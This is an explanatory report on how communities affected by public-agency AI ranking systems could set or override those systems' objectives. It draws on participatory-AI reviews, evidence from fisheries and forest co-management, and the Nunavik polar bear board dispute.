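# Letting affected communities set and override the objectives of AI systems that govern them

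## What does it mean for a community to set or override an AI system's objective?

Public agencies use AI systems to rank, score and flag people. The results can affect which families a child-welfare office investigates, who receives a benefit, or which streets the police watch. In August 2016, for example, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania began using a tool to score families for the risk of child maltreatment whenever someone called its hotline with an allegation (Pandey and Saxena, *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, 2026). The families did not buy the tool and do not run it.

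Research on participatory AI studies how the people an AI system governs could take part in designing and governing it. The field is young, but *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) traces its roots to Scandinavian workplaces of the 1970s and 80s, where researchers and unions wanted workers to have a say over new technology. The paper also notes that there is no agreed minimum standard for calling something participatory. Much of the field concerns how to gather people's views. A narrower and harder question is whether those people have the authority to set the system's objective, and to stop or change the system when it goes wrong.

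### A city that ranks damaged homes

In an invented example, a river floods a city, and the national government gives the city a repair fund that is too small for the damage. The city's housing department buys a ranking system from a software company. Households apply, an inspector records the damage, and the system uses the inspection, tax and census records to score each home. The department pays for repairs from the top of the list down until the money runs out. The department is the *operator*, the agency or company that runs the system. After the flood, some residents form a council. This council is a *community body*, an organised group that acts for the people on the list, though not necessarily one that all of them would have chosen.

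The system's *objective* is what its makers built it to achieve. Nobody writes it down in one place. It sits in four.

| Part of the objective | In the repair system | Who usually fixes it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target or proxy | The quantity the score estimates: here the cost of repairs, standing in for need | The vendor's analysts and department staff, around the time of the contract, given the data they have |
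| Weights | How far each recorded fact (damage, income, a disabled resident) moves the score | An analyst by hand, or a training procedure that fits the weights to past cases |
| Constraints | Limits on any ranking: the budget, one grant per home, only owners with a registered title | Legislators, the funder, the department's lawyers |
| Thresholds | Cut-offs that turn scores into actions: who gets a second inspection, whose file closes | Department managers, often to match the staff they have |

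A *proxy* is a measurable quantity used in place of what people care about. Repair cost, for example, is easy to estimate and roughly tracks need, but a ruined kitchen in a large house can cost more to fix than a failed roof on a small one. If the vendor trains the system to predict cost, training produces whatever weights best predict repair bills. If residents won a better training procedure, the system would predict those bills more accurately, but it would still rank by cost rather than need.

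Constraints can matter more than the score. A family that inherited its house without paperwork fails the title rule before the system ranks anything, so changing the weights cannot help them. Saying that residents "had input into the algorithm" therefore means very little without specifying which of the four parts they could change.

### Why the people on the list have no market power

An *affected non-user* is a person whose life is changed by the outputs of an AI system that someone else buys, runs and uses. In the flooded city, the department is the buyer, its caseworkers are the users, and the affected non-users are the flooded households, as well as tenants whose landlords never apply.

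A buyer who dislikes a product can choose another vendor, and a user can often stop using it, but a household has no other list to join. If it withdraws its application, the vendor still gets paid and the next household moves up. *To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle*, an undated opinion piece on the OECD's AI policy site, argues more generally that such systems are infrastructure acting on whole populations, and that individuals do not choose to use them.

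Residents of the flooded streets can vote, but an election bundles the repair list with everything else a city does, and those residents may be a small share of the voters. In an exchange reported in Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), Daniel Patrick Moynihan held that city councils already represent the community. Adam Walinsky answered with the example of Bedford-Stuyvesant, a New York neighbourhood of 450,000 people that got its first member of Congress only in 1968, through a lawsuit.

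Projects that set out to involve "the public" can also miss affected non-users. *Participatory AI?* (Young, 2025) sorts current practice by the tradition it comes from. Participatory action research, which comes from fields such as social work and urban planning, aims to move decisions to the people a policy hits hardest. Participatory design began with labour movements but now often serves to improve a product for its users. Deliberative democracy draws a random, stratified sample of the general public. In the repair case, participatory design would probably involve caseworkers, and deliberative democracy would probably involve a cross-section of the city, mostly people whose homes haven't flooded. Young worries that such a sample dilutes the concerns of those with the most at stake. Every flooded household does have an interest in its own rank, and taxpayers have a claim on how the fund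 is spent. These are reasons to hear the wider public as well as the households, but they don't justify letting the public stand in for them.

This kind of substitution happens in practice. According to Pandey and Saxena, the outside stakeholders in Allegheny County's description of its community engagement were agency staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. They read 22 documents on three American systems and found none that described the families being scored as participants.

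### Four kinds of override

An *override* is a decision that reverses an output, suspends a system, changes its objective or forbids its use.

Suppose a house ranks too low because the inspector missed a cracked foundation, and an appeals officer moves it up. This corrects one output without changing the system. Because the fund is fixed, it also pushes another household below the funding cutoff. Even many successful appeals would not change the target, although the residents' council might see a pattern in them that suggests where to look for problems.

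Suspension stops the ranking for everybody, for example after the council discovers that the software treats missing income records as high incomes. Homes still need repairs in the meantime, so suspension needs a *fallback*, the procedure that applies while a system is suspended or the parties disagree. Inspectors might sort homes by hand, or the department might pay in order of application. Without a fallback, the people who asked for the suspension are harmed most by it, which gives the department a good argument against ever granting a suspension.

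A change of objective affects all later rankings. The council might replace repair cost with whether a home is safe to live in, or remove the title rule. This is harder for the council than saying no, because somebody has to turn a judgement such as "unsafe homes first" into numbers the software can apply. The department may also lack the authority to change parts of the objective. If the national government wrote the title rule, the housing director cannot drop it, even if he or she wants to.

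The last kind is refusal, where the city decides not to rank homes by software at all. Refusal is easiest before anyone signs a contract. Afterwards, the department has spent the money and may have forgotten how it used to do the job. *The urban right to AI* (2026) draws on earlier critics to argue more generally that participation has little power over the foundational choices if it begins after developers have fixed objectives and datasets. A city that refuses the software must still decide which homes get priority, and officials who rank them by hand also follow some objective, which they may never have written down.

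### Arnstein's ladder

A community can have more or less say over an AI system's objective, and researchers still use Arnstein's 1969 scale to describe how much. Arnstein had been chief adviser on citizen participation for Model Cities, a US federal programme for blighted neighbourhoods, and had seen officials call almost anything "participation". She ranked eight kinds of participation as rungs on a ladder, according to how much power citizens have to determine the final plan.

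Arnstein counted the bottom two rungs of her ladder, manipulation and therapy, as no participation at all. Manipulation puts people on rubber-stamp committees, and therapy tries to cure them of their supposed pathologies. She called informing, consultation and placation tokenism, because they let people hear, speak and advise while officials still make the decisions. Citizens begin to share power at partnership, where the two sides negotiate and neither can change the ground rules alone. The top two rungs are delegated power, where citizens hold most of the seats or a veto, and citizen control, where they run the programme themselves.

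*Consultation* means asking for views that the operator is free to ignore. The housing department can hold a hearing on the weights and then leave them unchanged. A *shared decision*, which Arnstein calls partnership, would need a joint board where the department and the residents' council must both agree before the weights change. Under *delegated authority*, the department or the state has given the council the power to decide, so officials who want different weights have to persuade the council.

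Residents of New Haven, Connecticut, soon went from being consulted on a city plan to holding most of the control over it. At a public meeting on the city's Model Cities proposal, officials asked for a show of hands on items such as a health clinic and called this participation in planning. Residents had seen similar exercises before and demanded control. A corporation formed by residents of the Hill neighbourhood then obtained $110,000 of the city's $117,000 planning grant, the power to prepare the whole plan, and eleven of the twenty-one seats on the board that reviewed it. Arnstein counted only about fifteen of the program's first seventy-five cities as sharing significant power, and in all but one of them angry citizens had forced the negotiation.

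Even in New Haven, the city council kept a final veto because federal rules required its approval. The council also has the final say in Oakland, California, whose surveillance ordinance Pandey and Saxena treat as the strongest arrangement they examined. Oakland's council may approve a surveillance technology only after considering the recommendation of a civilian Privacy Advisory Commission and finding that the benefits outweigh the costs. This compulsory consultation is a real improvement on a hearing that officials can skip, but the commission's role is still only advisory.

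Consultation can sometimes change an objective. Planners in Denver assumed that residents whom local shopkeepers overcharged needed consumer education. Residents pointed out that the same shopkeepers gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, and the planners agreed to set up credit institutions instead. In AI terms, the planners replaced the target because they were willing to listen to residents, though nothing obliged them to listen. Arnstein also describes surveys in which poor mothers ranked small playgrounds first among their wishes without knowing that free health insurance might be an option. What people ask for depends on what they think is on offer, so a survey about weights will not reveal that they would have preferred a different target.

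Arnstein acknowledged that the ladder is a simplification, since neither the powerful nor the powerless form a single bloc and a realistic ladder might have 150 rungs. She also listed objections to community control that she asked readers to take seriously, including higher cost, lower efficiency, and openings for opportunists within the community. For AI, a further difficulty is that the ladder measures how much power people have but not which decisions they have power over. For example, a residents' council could have full control over the design of the application form and no say over the system's target.

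### What reviews of participatory AI have found

In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) added that missing dimension. For each project, they asked why it involved people, what was open to their input, who took part and in what form, and placed the answers on a range from consulting people to letting them own the process. They applied this scheme to 80 research papers that reported using participatory methods to design an AI system, and interviewed 12 researchers and practitioners who had written some of those papers.

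All 80 projects took input on the user interface. Eight involved people in shaping the system's scope and purpose. Eight took input on the type of model and its features, on the objective or loss function (the formula that training is designed to minimise), or on decision thresholds. None allowed participants to rule out AI. Project leads picked the participants in 74 of the 80. Of the 68 projects that elicited preferences or values, 57 engaged their participants only once, and one interviewee said, "when I say participatory, I mean two hours".

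Some teams used only stand-ins for the affected people. Teachers role-played children, trained actors played patients, and company employees spoke for their own demographic groups.

The zero may partly reflect how the sample was chosen. As Delgado and colleagues point out, these were AI projects by definition, and a project that talked to residents and then decided against building anything would be unlikely to have produced a paper for the sample. The papers also come from computing conferences, so they are weak evidence about what housing departments do. The eights probably make the field look better than it is. They count input, which a team may ignore, and they count users alongside everyone else, so at most eight projects in the sample gave affected non-users a decision over the objective.

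*Frameworks, Methods and Shared Tasks* (Magana Arango and Shilton, 2025), a review of 95 projects, describes an exception called WeBuildAI. People connected with a food-donation service scored how heavily its matching algorithm should weigh each factor, and later chose among models built from their answers.

A newer mapping, *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026), catalogued 131 projects, including those 95, and found participation in problem formulation in 85 of them and in governance in 72. It classed 39 as community-led and only 6 as public consultation. These more encouraging figures are not evidence of progress since 2023, because Mushkani included a project only if public documents showed a mechanism through which people could influence decisions, which excludes much of what Delgado and colleagues counted. He also warns against treating the figures as estimates of how common participation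 is. Even among projects selected for influence, only 16 involved people in model training and 9 in model development, the stages at which a learned system acquires its weights. People seem to participate mainly when a team describes the problem and when it reviews the results, and much less often in between.

Other work from 2026 supports this, with less evidence. Lupetti, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Participatory AI & Social Justice*, still describe participation as mostly short-term and consultative, but their text is a proposal for a conference panel and reports no new count. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) observes that governance frameworks rarely tie community input to changes in a system, and that a single objective function is hard to defend when communities' values diverge.

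Pandey and Saxena argue that the pattern persists because agencies record participation as meeting counts and coded feedback, and a demand not to deploy a system fits neither, so it drops out of the official account. They closely read three cases that they picked to illustrate different versions of the problem, but a demand missing from a document may still have been argued over in a meeting. If they are right, though, official records are less likely to preserve refusal than any other kind of override.

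### Two practices with a longer record

Very few AI systems have operated under a community's authority, so most evidence about how such authority works has to come from elsewhere. Two practices come closest.

*Participatory modelling* means building or revising a formal model together with the people whose situation it describes. A modeller and a group of farmers might draw which quantities affect which, argue about what is missing, run the model, and change it when the output looks wrong to those who know the land. The farmers contribute some *tacit knowledge*, which people use in practice but cannot fully put into words or data. Like an AI system, such a model has variables, weights and often an explicit goal, and non-specialists have tried to change all of them. The main difference is size. A model drawn on a wall is small enough for people to question, whereas many machine-learning systems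 combine more variables than a person can follow, a difficulty that Delgado and colleagues list among those peculiar to AI.

*Co-management* is an arrangement in which a government and local people share authority over a resource such as a fishery, a forest or a herd. As with the repair list, the state holds the legal power, local people cannot opt out of the rule, and the rule is often a number, such as a catch limit, that experts derive from a model. Some of these arrangements have run for decades, long enough for people to see what happens after the initial enthusiasm fades. The comparison is weakest on bargaining power. A fisheries ministry needs fishers to cooperate because inspectors cannot watch every net, whereas the housing department needs nothing from the households on its list. A residents' council would therefore need another source of leverage, such as a statute or the terms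 of the city's contract with the vendor.

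## What has shared control of fisheries, forests and wildlife achieved?

The arapaima is an Amazonian fish that can grow to three metres and 200 kilograms. It surfaces for air every 5 to 15 minutes, which makes it easy to harpoon, and by the 1990s fishers had depleted it in parts of Brazil. The government had set a closed season and a minimum size but lacked the resources to enforce them. In 1996 its environmental agency in effect banned arapaima fishing across the state of Amazonas.

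*Assessing social–ecological feedbacks in small-scale fisheries* (Castello, Abreu and colleagues, 2026) describes how legal fishing came back. In 1999 a local organisation, the Mamirauá Institute, developed a form of co-management in which expert fishers count the arapaima in their own lakes each year as the fish surface. The fishers, the institute and the agency use the counts to set a cautious quota for the following year. The agency then lets the fishers catch that number, provided they follow the size and season rules and patrol the lakes themselves. In the first four communities, the population rose from about 50 fish per square kilometre to about 500 in ten years. By 2023 the agency had authorised 407 communities to fish in this way.

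It is uncertain how much of the tenfold rise the scheme caused, because the four communities were compared with their own past, not with similar lakes outside the scheme. Neighbouring communities then asked to join, so the ones that followed were probably keener than average. Castello and colleagues also report that the agency sets quotas in the same way everywhere, although lakes differ enormously in how many fish they hold. They add that fishers on patrol have no formal power to punish offenders, who may be their relatives, and that cheap illegal fish keep prices too low to cover the cost of the patrols.

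One fishery can't show how often such arrangements help, so researchers have also compared many sites at once.

### Reefs in five countries

In *Comanagement of coral reef social-ecological systems* (2012), Cinner, McClanahan and colleagues studied 42 co-managed reef fisheries in Kenya, Tanzania, Madagascar, Indonesia and Papua New Guinea. They interviewed 960 reef users, as well as local leaders, and counted fish underwater.

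54% of users thought co-management had helped their livelihoods, and 88% said that people mostly or fully obeyed the rules. Both figures are based on opinion, and people may be reluctant to tell a visitor that their neighbours break the rules. The team also chose the sites deliberately to cover a wide range of conditions, so the percentages describe these 42 sites, not reef co-management in general.

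The fish counts are more objective evidence. Co-managed reefs held about 350 kilograms of fish per hectare (95% uncertainty interval 265 to 450), compared with 177 (116 to 261) on reefs with no local management and 619 where fishing was illegal. The intervals for the co-managed and unmanaged reefs don't overlap, so the difference between them is unlikely to be due to chance.

It is less clear whether co-management caused the gap. The figures for unmanaged and closed reefs came from parallel studies, and nobody had assigned communities to an arrangement. Communities that still had plenty of fish may have been more willing to organise. Access to markets could also explain part of the gap. Among the co-managed reefs, the amount of fish depended most on market access and on how heavily people relied on the sea, and the comparison with unmanaged reefs does not appear to adjust for either.

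Cinner and colleagues also tested some of the "design principles" that the political scientist Elinor Ostrom linked to lasting shared management. These include clear boundaries, penalties that rise with repeated offences, and a say for users in changing the rules. Fisheries that followed such principles tended to have better results for livelihoods, and rising penalties were associated with better compliance. But the principles had little relation to the amount of fish. Cinner and colleagues point out that people who organise well may use that ability to catch more. Similarly, a residents' council overseeing an AI system could be fair, popular and well run while the worst-damaged homes still wait for repairs.

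Wealthier users were more likely to report gains, but the team found no evidence that co-management harmed the poor. In *Disparities in the impacts of co-management on fishers' livelihoods*, more fishers saw the effects as equal than as unequal. Among those who saw disparities, more reported losses than gains, and wealth and distance to markets again helped predict them.

### What happens when researchers pool the studies

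*Assessing the impact of fisheries co-management interventions in developing countries* (Evans, Cherrett and Pemsl, 2011) combined 29 case studies covering 90 sites. Overall, co-management improved the management process, including participation and compliance, and results such as household income and the state of the fish. But most of the data came from the Philippines, and the remaining data supported few general conclusions.

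Seven years later, Whitehouse and Fowler (2018) repeated the analysis in *Meta-analysis reveals that fisheries co-management alters socio-economic outcomes...*, using newer studies and adding fisheries in richer countries. From nearly 400 papers, they kept 32 that compared a co-managed fishery with its own past or with a similar fishery that was not co-managed. Only 12 of these, covering 17 schemes, had enough data to calculate a *response ratio*, which is the average score under co-management divided by the average score without it. A ratio above 1 means the score was higher under co-management.

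Scores for participation, influence, compliance and control over the fishery rose by 35% to 48%. Conflict, household income and access to the fishery did not change consistently. The score for the health of the fish stock fell by about a fifth (ratio 0.79, 95% confidence interval 0.69 to 0.91). Whitehouse and Fowler also made a simpler tally of gains and losses across all the studies, in which access fell in 11 of 20 cases and rose in the other 9. This is weak evidence that co-management shuts people out of fisheries.

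The fall in stock health seems to contradict the fish counts on the reefs, which may be partly because the studies made different comparisons. A stock can shrink after a scheme begins and still be larger than the stock in the next bay without one. Governments often try co-management as a last resort, when fish are already disappearing, and the schemes in this review had run for only about seven years on average.

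Another difference between the two studies is that Cinner and colleagues counted fish, whereas Whitehouse and Fowler relied on users' opinions of the stock's health. Fishers who have started going to meetings about overfishing may rate an unchanged stock as less healthy than before. Opinion data can mislead in either direction, so the fall in perceived stock health is a reason to doubt the ecological benefits, but it doesn't prove that co-management harms fish.

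*Publication bias* is also a problem. Studies with striking results are more likely to be published, so failed or uneventful schemes may go unreported. Whitehouse and Fowler checked for this by plotting each study's result against its sample size. The studies that found no change or a decline in participation and similar measures had the largest samples, which suggests that small studies with favourable results raise the average. They also offer an explanation that doesn't involve bias. Small samples often come from small fisheries, where it is easier for everyone to take part.

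More recent work still relies heavily on opinion. *Impacts of Diverse Stakeholder Participation on Fisheries Management* (Mangubhai, Smith and colleagues, 2026) examined nine fisheries that involve many kinds of people in decisions. Practitioners who knew these fisheries believed that this diversity had improved management, but the researchers found no strong empirical evidence that it affected outcomes.

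### Does more power give better results?

Co-management can mean a joint board with real authority or a meeting where officials present a finished plan, so averaging results across both reveals little about whether giving local people more power improves them. *Is it just conservation?* (Dawson, Coolsaet and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 648 studies of conservation sites, including forests, coasts and hunting reserves, and sorted them by which of six roles Indigenous peoples and local communities played. It coded the ecological results of 170 cases and the social results of 288 as positive, mixed or negative.

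| Role of local people | What the role means | Ecological results: positive / negative (cases) | Social results: positive / negative (cases) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Excluded | No control and no discernible benefit | 25% / 38% (8) | 0% / 70% (30) |
| Consultees | Officials inform or compensate them after the main decisions | 25% / 44% (36) | 1% / 42% (74) |
| Stakeholders | One voice among many, with limited influence | 18% / 35% (40) | 8% / 16% (87) |
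| Partners | Roughly equal influence with the state or another organisation | 64% / 5% (39) | 27% / 3% (62) |
| Primary control | Local people lead, within outside legal limits | 74% / 0% (27) | 64% / 0% (28) |
| Autonomous | Full authority over the territory | 85% / 10% (20) | 57% / 14% (7) |

The remaining cases in each row had mixed results. One example of the consultee role is the Munyamadzi Corridor in Zambia, where a new hunting and conservation area in 1987 overrode the Bisa people's own institutions and restricted their farming and grazing. The Bisa were due a share of the hunting revenue in return, but it was negligible compared with what they had lost.

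In a regression, outcomes for nature were significantly better under the three roles with the most power than under exclusion, while consultees and stakeholders showed no detectable difference from exclusion. Dawson and colleagues warn that the large jump between stakeholders and partners depends heavily on the poor results of only 40 stakeholder cases. The excluded group, which serves as the baseline, has only eight cases. Outcomes for people improved more gradually across the roles, and even consultees did somewhat better than those with no role.

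Dawson and colleagues also left out 42 ecological studies whose authors or funders had possible ties to the project under study. Of these, 62% reported positive results for nature and 2% reported negative ones, compared with 47% and 22% of the 170 studies that remained.

The possibility that the forest was already healthy before the community gained power is harder to rule out. In 11 of the 20 autonomous cases, communities had looked after the place for generations, with no identifiable starting date. A community that cut down its forest a century ago has left nothing for researchers to study, so the old arrangements that survive will tend to look good. The coding could also exaggerate the link between a community's role and the outcome, because one researcher usually read both from the same article, and an author who admires a community may describe both generously.

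A separate review, *Equity through Co-management in small-scale fisheries* (Gammage, Gurney and colleagues, 2025), found a similar pattern for fairness. It identified 30 studies that assessed how fairly small-scale fisheries shared benefits and decisions. Equity improved more often under delegated and cooperative arrangements, where communities hold or share power. Consultative arrangements more often brought no change or a decline. Only seven studies robustly documented that inclusive participation helped, so the review supports this pattern but does not prove it. Still, consultation did poorly in both reviews, which used different measures. This is probably the most relevant finding for AI in the natural-resource literature, because Lupetti and colleagues describe participation in AI as mostly consultative.

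### Community forests can cost people their rights

Shared control of forests has a drawback that is less clear in the fisheries data. In *A global analysis of the social and environmental outcomes of community forests*, Hajjar, Oldekop and colleagues examined what happened to the forest, people's incomes and their rights to use forest products in 643 cases from 51 countries.

| Outcome | Cases reporting it | Improved | Worsened |
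| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forest condition | 524 | 56% | 32% |
| Income | 316 | 68% | 6% |
| Rights to use the forest | 249 | 34% | 54% |

Governments and charities promote community forestry partly to strengthen local rights, so the last row is surprising. People often lost rights because the arrangement was made official. The new management plan might ban villagers from hunting or cutting wood as local custom had allowed, or the new group of rights holders might exclude them. Incomes could still rise, perhaps because members could now sell some forest products legally. Benefits became less equally shared in half of the 274 cases with data on sharing, and in many of the cases where incomes rose but rights shrank, village elites took most of the forest income. Only 18% of the 122 cases with data on all three outcomes improved on all of them.

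Stronger rights did not seem to harm the forest. Where rights grew, forest condition held steady or improved in 75% of cases, and incomes did not fall in any. But many forests improved while people's rights shrank, possibly because the new rules kept people out and let the trees recover. A conservation agency might count such a case as a success even if families could no longer collect wood.

Most of these studies cannot separate the effect of community management from other changes. Hajjar and colleagues required every study to include some comparison, over time or between places, but only 8% of the cases used the strongest designs for measuring impact. More than half of the data on local conditions were missing, so the team estimated the missing values statistically before analysing which conditions favour success. *The data not collected on community forestry*, which examines the same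 267 publications, also found that South Asia was heavily over-represented.

Ekanayake, Cirella and Xie (2020), in *Impacts of community forestry on forest condition*, used a stronger design in Sri Lanka. They compared forests inside and outside a community programme, before and after it began, and subtracted the change outside from the change inside. This removes the effect of anything that changed both groups equally, such as good rains producing more seedlings everywhere. They found that the programme increased the density of seedlings and saplings and reduced human disturbance, including fires. This is good evidence that the programme helped that type of forest, but the study covers one part of one country and doesn't measure effects on people's rights.

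### Randomised trials of community monitoring

Even a careful comparison can mislead if the most enthusiastic communities volunteer, a problem that random assignment avoids. *Adoption of community monitoring improves common pool resource management across contexts*, by Slough, Rubenson and colleagues, reports coordinated trials in Brazil, China, Costa Rica, Liberia, Peru and Uganda. The researchers randomly assigned 400 communities to a monitoring programme and collected data in another 347 without one.

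Purohit reports, in a policy brief of the same title, that the programme's partner organisations began with community workshops in every country except China. They then trained and paid local people to monitor groundwater, surface water or forests and to report every month or quarter for at least a year. Residents saw the results through leaflets or meetings, and in most countries the body that managed the resource received them too.

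The researchers used physical measurements such as forest loss, water pollutants and the electricity used by well pumps, so the main result does not depend on opinion. Monitoring reduced resource use and made people more satisfied and better informed, all by modest amounts. According to Purohit, the effects were largest where overuse was most acute. People's willingness to protect the resource did not change consistently, rising in Liberia and falling in Peru.

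These are the best-designed studies of the group, but they tested only a small transfer of power. The programme gave communities trained observers and better information without giving them new authority to set a quota or close a forest. Evidence that such authority improves results still comes mainly from studies without random assignment.

### Does this evidence apply to AI?

None of these evaluations involved AI, so using them to predict what would happen with a repair list or a child-welfare score is an argument by analogy.

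The analogy with AI is weakest on how co-management works. Co-management helps partly because fishers, who cause overfishing, are more willing to follow rules they helped write. Flooded households do not cause the errors in a ranking, so better compliance, one of the most consistent gains in fisheries, has almost no counterpart in AI.

Communities that monitor other people's behaviour, such as the Peruvian communities whose forests outsiders were exploiting, are a closer match for communities governed by an AI system. In Peru the monitoring programme reduced residents' willingness to help protect the forest. The researchers attribute the contrast with Liberia to different local institutions. Another plausible explanation is that people lose heart when they can record a harm but can't stop it, though the trials did not test this. If so, giving residents a dashboard of an AI system's errors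 without the power to override it could backfire.

A fish stock can also grow, so if everyone catches less for a few years, everyone may catch more later. That gives a divided community a reason to agree. The flooded city's repair fund is fixed, so a residents' council would probably find it harder to agree on weights than fishers do on a quota. This difference matters less for systems that accuse people, such as software that flags benefit fraud, because fewer false accusations could help many claimants with little harm to the others.

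Fishers see their resource every day, and experienced ones can count arapaima when the fish come up to breathe. But a household sees at most its own rank, and it cannot tell whether a low rank comes from a mistake, a sensible priority or a rule that works against its whole street without comparing itself with many other homes.

Groundwater is a better comparison for AI systems than fish, since nobody can see how much is left. The Brazilian trial introduced groundwater monitoring in 80 communities, and *Understanding uptake of community groundwater monitoring in rural Brazil* reports that few adopted it despite careful preparation. Adoption was less likely where leaders or residents found it difficult to coordinate. Purohit mentions other possible reasons, including instruments that could not be used everywhere and partner organisations with a weak local presence. In the Costa Rican trial,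 which also covered groundwater, at least 80% of communities kept up their monitoring in every quarter. People can apparently monitor what they cannot see if they have working tools and local support. For an AI system, the main tool would be access to outputs for many people at once, which normally only the operator or vendor has.

People also need to know that they share a problem. Fishers on the same lake usually know one another and know where the lake ends. People scored by a benefits system may live hundreds of kilometres apart, and many do not know they are being scored.

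Even fishing communities have trouble defining who belongs and keeping outsiders away. In the reef study, compliance was lowest where communities had exclusive fishing rights. Marriages between members and non-members blurred who belonged, and people in paddled or sailed boats could not catch intruders with motors. Hajjar and colleagues found that smaller groups were more likely to improve both forest condition and rights. The natural-resource evidence therefore applies best to AI systems tied to a place, such as a flood-repair list or software that directs police to particular streets, and least to systems whose subjects share only a record in the same database.

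The findings about power apply better to AI systems than the findings about fish, because they concern how officials treat people whose views they are free to ignore. Whitehouse and Fowler noticed that successful fisheries schemes tended to have funding and dedicated staff, although they had too little data to test this. A council of volunteers, many of them repairing their own homes, would probably struggle to audit a ranking system without similar help.

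Some people lost informal rights in community forests, and a formal appeals process could cause a similar loss in the flooded city. Suppose a resident can now phone a caseworker, who quietly corrects an obvious mistake. If the city replaces this with an appeals board that hears only registered owners, residents as a group gain an official right, but tenants and families without a title lose their way of getting mistakes corrected. Communities that already managed their forest by custom were more likely to see gains in forest, income and rights together. A city should therefore find out how residents already get errors corrected before it designs a formal procedure.

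## Who decides when a community body and the authority disagree?

Communities that share power with a government seem to do better than those it merely consults. But the two sides can look at the same evidence and want different numbers, so they need a rule for settling disagreements. In northern Canada, a minister can change the number a wildlife board has chosen. On the islands of Haida Gwaii, the Haida Nation and the province of British Columbia set the logging limit jointly. In German workplaces, an outside arbitrator can decide, and that rule already applies to AI.

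### When a minister can change the board's number

Since the mid-1970s, Canada has negotiated modern treaties, known as land-claims agreements, with Indigenous peoples whose lands earlier treaties did not cover. White (2004), in *Strengthening indigenous peoples' influence*, explains that the Indigenous party gives up its claim to most of the land in return for money, some land of its own and a formal role in managing wildlife and the environment. Boards carry out much of that role.

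The board for Nunavut, a territory where most people are Inuit, has nine members. According to Polar Bears Canada, four represent Inuit organisations, four represent governments, and the chair is independent. According to a presentation by Akearok (2021), the board makes decisions at meetings with a quorum of five, but the relevant minister has the final say.

A similar board covers the waters around Nunavik, the Inuit region of northern Quebec. The Makivik Corporation, which represents the Nunavik Inuit, appoints three of its seven members. Ministers appoint another three and choose the chair from names that the members put forward. The agreement gives this board "sole authority" to set the *total allowable take*, the number of animals that hunters may legally kill each year. It also gives government "ultimate responsibility for wildlife management". The Federal Court of Appeal (2021) described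 how the agreement fits these two promises together:

1. The board sends the minister an initial decision, which it keeps confidential.
2. The minister accepts or rejects it, and must give written reasons for a rejection. The minister cannot change the number at this stage.
3. The board reconsiders in light of those reasons and sends a final decision, which it may publish.
4. The minister accepts, rejects or varies the final decision, again with reasons for any rejection or change.

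When acting for conservation, both the board and the minister may restrict Inuit hunting only as far as necessary. They can still disagree about how far that is, as they did in 2015.

### The polar bear dispute

In 2012 the federal environment minister asked the Nunavik board to set limits on polar bear hunting. The board began with the Southern Hudson Bay population, which Cree hunters and the Inuit of Nunavut also hunt. Makivik's lawyer told the Federal Court (2019) that Nunavik Inuit had never before faced a legally enforceable quota on polar bears. The board waited for an aerial survey, whose revised estimate was about 943 bears, then held a three-day public hearing and commissioned a study of Inuit knowledge.

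In July 2015 the board and its Cree counterpart set the take at 28 bears a year. The boards considered this the low end of past harvests and believed the population had stayed stable at that level. Two months later the federal and Nunavut governments rejected the decision. The governments wanted hunters to take no more than 4.5% of the population, or about 42 bears in total among everyone who hunts it, and to kill two males for every female. The boards reconsidered and, in December, repeated their figure of 28. They also rejected the sex ratio, arguing that it went against Inuit values and tended to remove the fittest breeders.

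In October 2016 the federal minister cut the take to 23 and imposed the ratio. She also rejected or changed four of the boards' other hunting rules, although the federal government had objected to none of them in its letter of September 2015. Makivik went to court, and the case made the minister's file public. Officials had written in the file that they found the boards' evidence on Inuit knowledge hard to use, partly because it did not state how many people had been interviewed, but nobody had told the boards this.

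| Question | Federal Court, 2019 | Federal Court of Appeal, 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Could the minister cut 28 to 23 out of caution? | Yes, this was reasonable | Yes, the agreement let her judge what was prudent |
| Did she have to tell the boards about officials' doubts over the Inuit knowledge? | No | Yes, keeping silent breached the honour of the Crown |
| Could she change hunting rules that the first rejection had not mentioned? | She had the power but used it unreasonably | Failing to raise the objections earlier breached the honour of the Crown |
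| What remedy followed? | None; the court dismissed the case | A declaration that the Crown had not carried out the process honourably |

The *honour of the Crown* is a constitutional principle that requires Canadian governments to deal honourably with Indigenous peoples. The appeal judges reasoned that a board cannot reconsider "in light of" reasons it has never seen, so the reasons a minister gives must be the real ones. They did not require the two sides to keep talking outside the four steps.

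The boards' side also argued that a minister may overrule a board only when its decision is unreasonable or unlawful. The appeal judges disagreed, because the agreement contains no such general limit. When the board decides how many animals Inuit need, however, the agreement lets the minister reject its decision only if the evidence fails to support it. The negotiators had therefore considered a tighter rule and used it in just one place. People who want to limit when an authority can overrule a community should write that limit into the arrangement, since a court may refuse to add it later.

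Makivik won its argument about reasons but did not get the 28 bears back. It had dropped its request to cancel the minister's decision and asked only for declarations. According to the Federal Courts Reports summary of the 2019 judgment, the first judge thought even a declaration was premature because the parties were still learning to use the process. The appeal judges granted one, partly because the parties were about to follow the same steps for two other bear populations.

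By then almost five years had passed since the minister's decision. If a housing department changed the weights set by a residents' council for reasons it did not disclose, it would probably have spent the repair fund before a declaration came five years later. A duty to give honest reasons helps most when somebody can enforce it before the decision takes effect.

### How often do ministers overrule boards?

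The polar bear case was the first time the federal minister had varied one of the Nunavik board's decisions, so it can't show how often ministers do this. The best evidence comes from *Not the Almighty* (2008), political scientist Graham White's study of boards in Canada's three northern territories, which draws on documents, meetings he attended and interviews with several dozen people. Of roughly two dozen boards, few had more than one or two recommendations overturned by governments. This is a rough count of refusals without the total number of recommendations, so it can't be used to calculate an acceptance rate.

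According to Wright's (2021) review, Graham White's 2020 book *Indigenous Empowerment through Co-management* reached a similar conclusion, that Indigenous peoples "can and do wield significant influence" through the boards. The review does not give an acceptance rate either.

White attributes the low number of refusals partly to a "negative option": most recommendations take effect unless the minister objects within a set period, usually 60 or 90 days. An ordinary advisory committee has to persuade a busy minister to act. Here, a minister who wants to block a recommendation has to find the time, put the objections in writing and take the political blame. In some cases the minister also has fewer options. A federal minister can approve or reject the Nunavut Water Board's licences for large projects such as diamond mines but cannot rewrite their conditions, and has no power over its licences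 for small projects.

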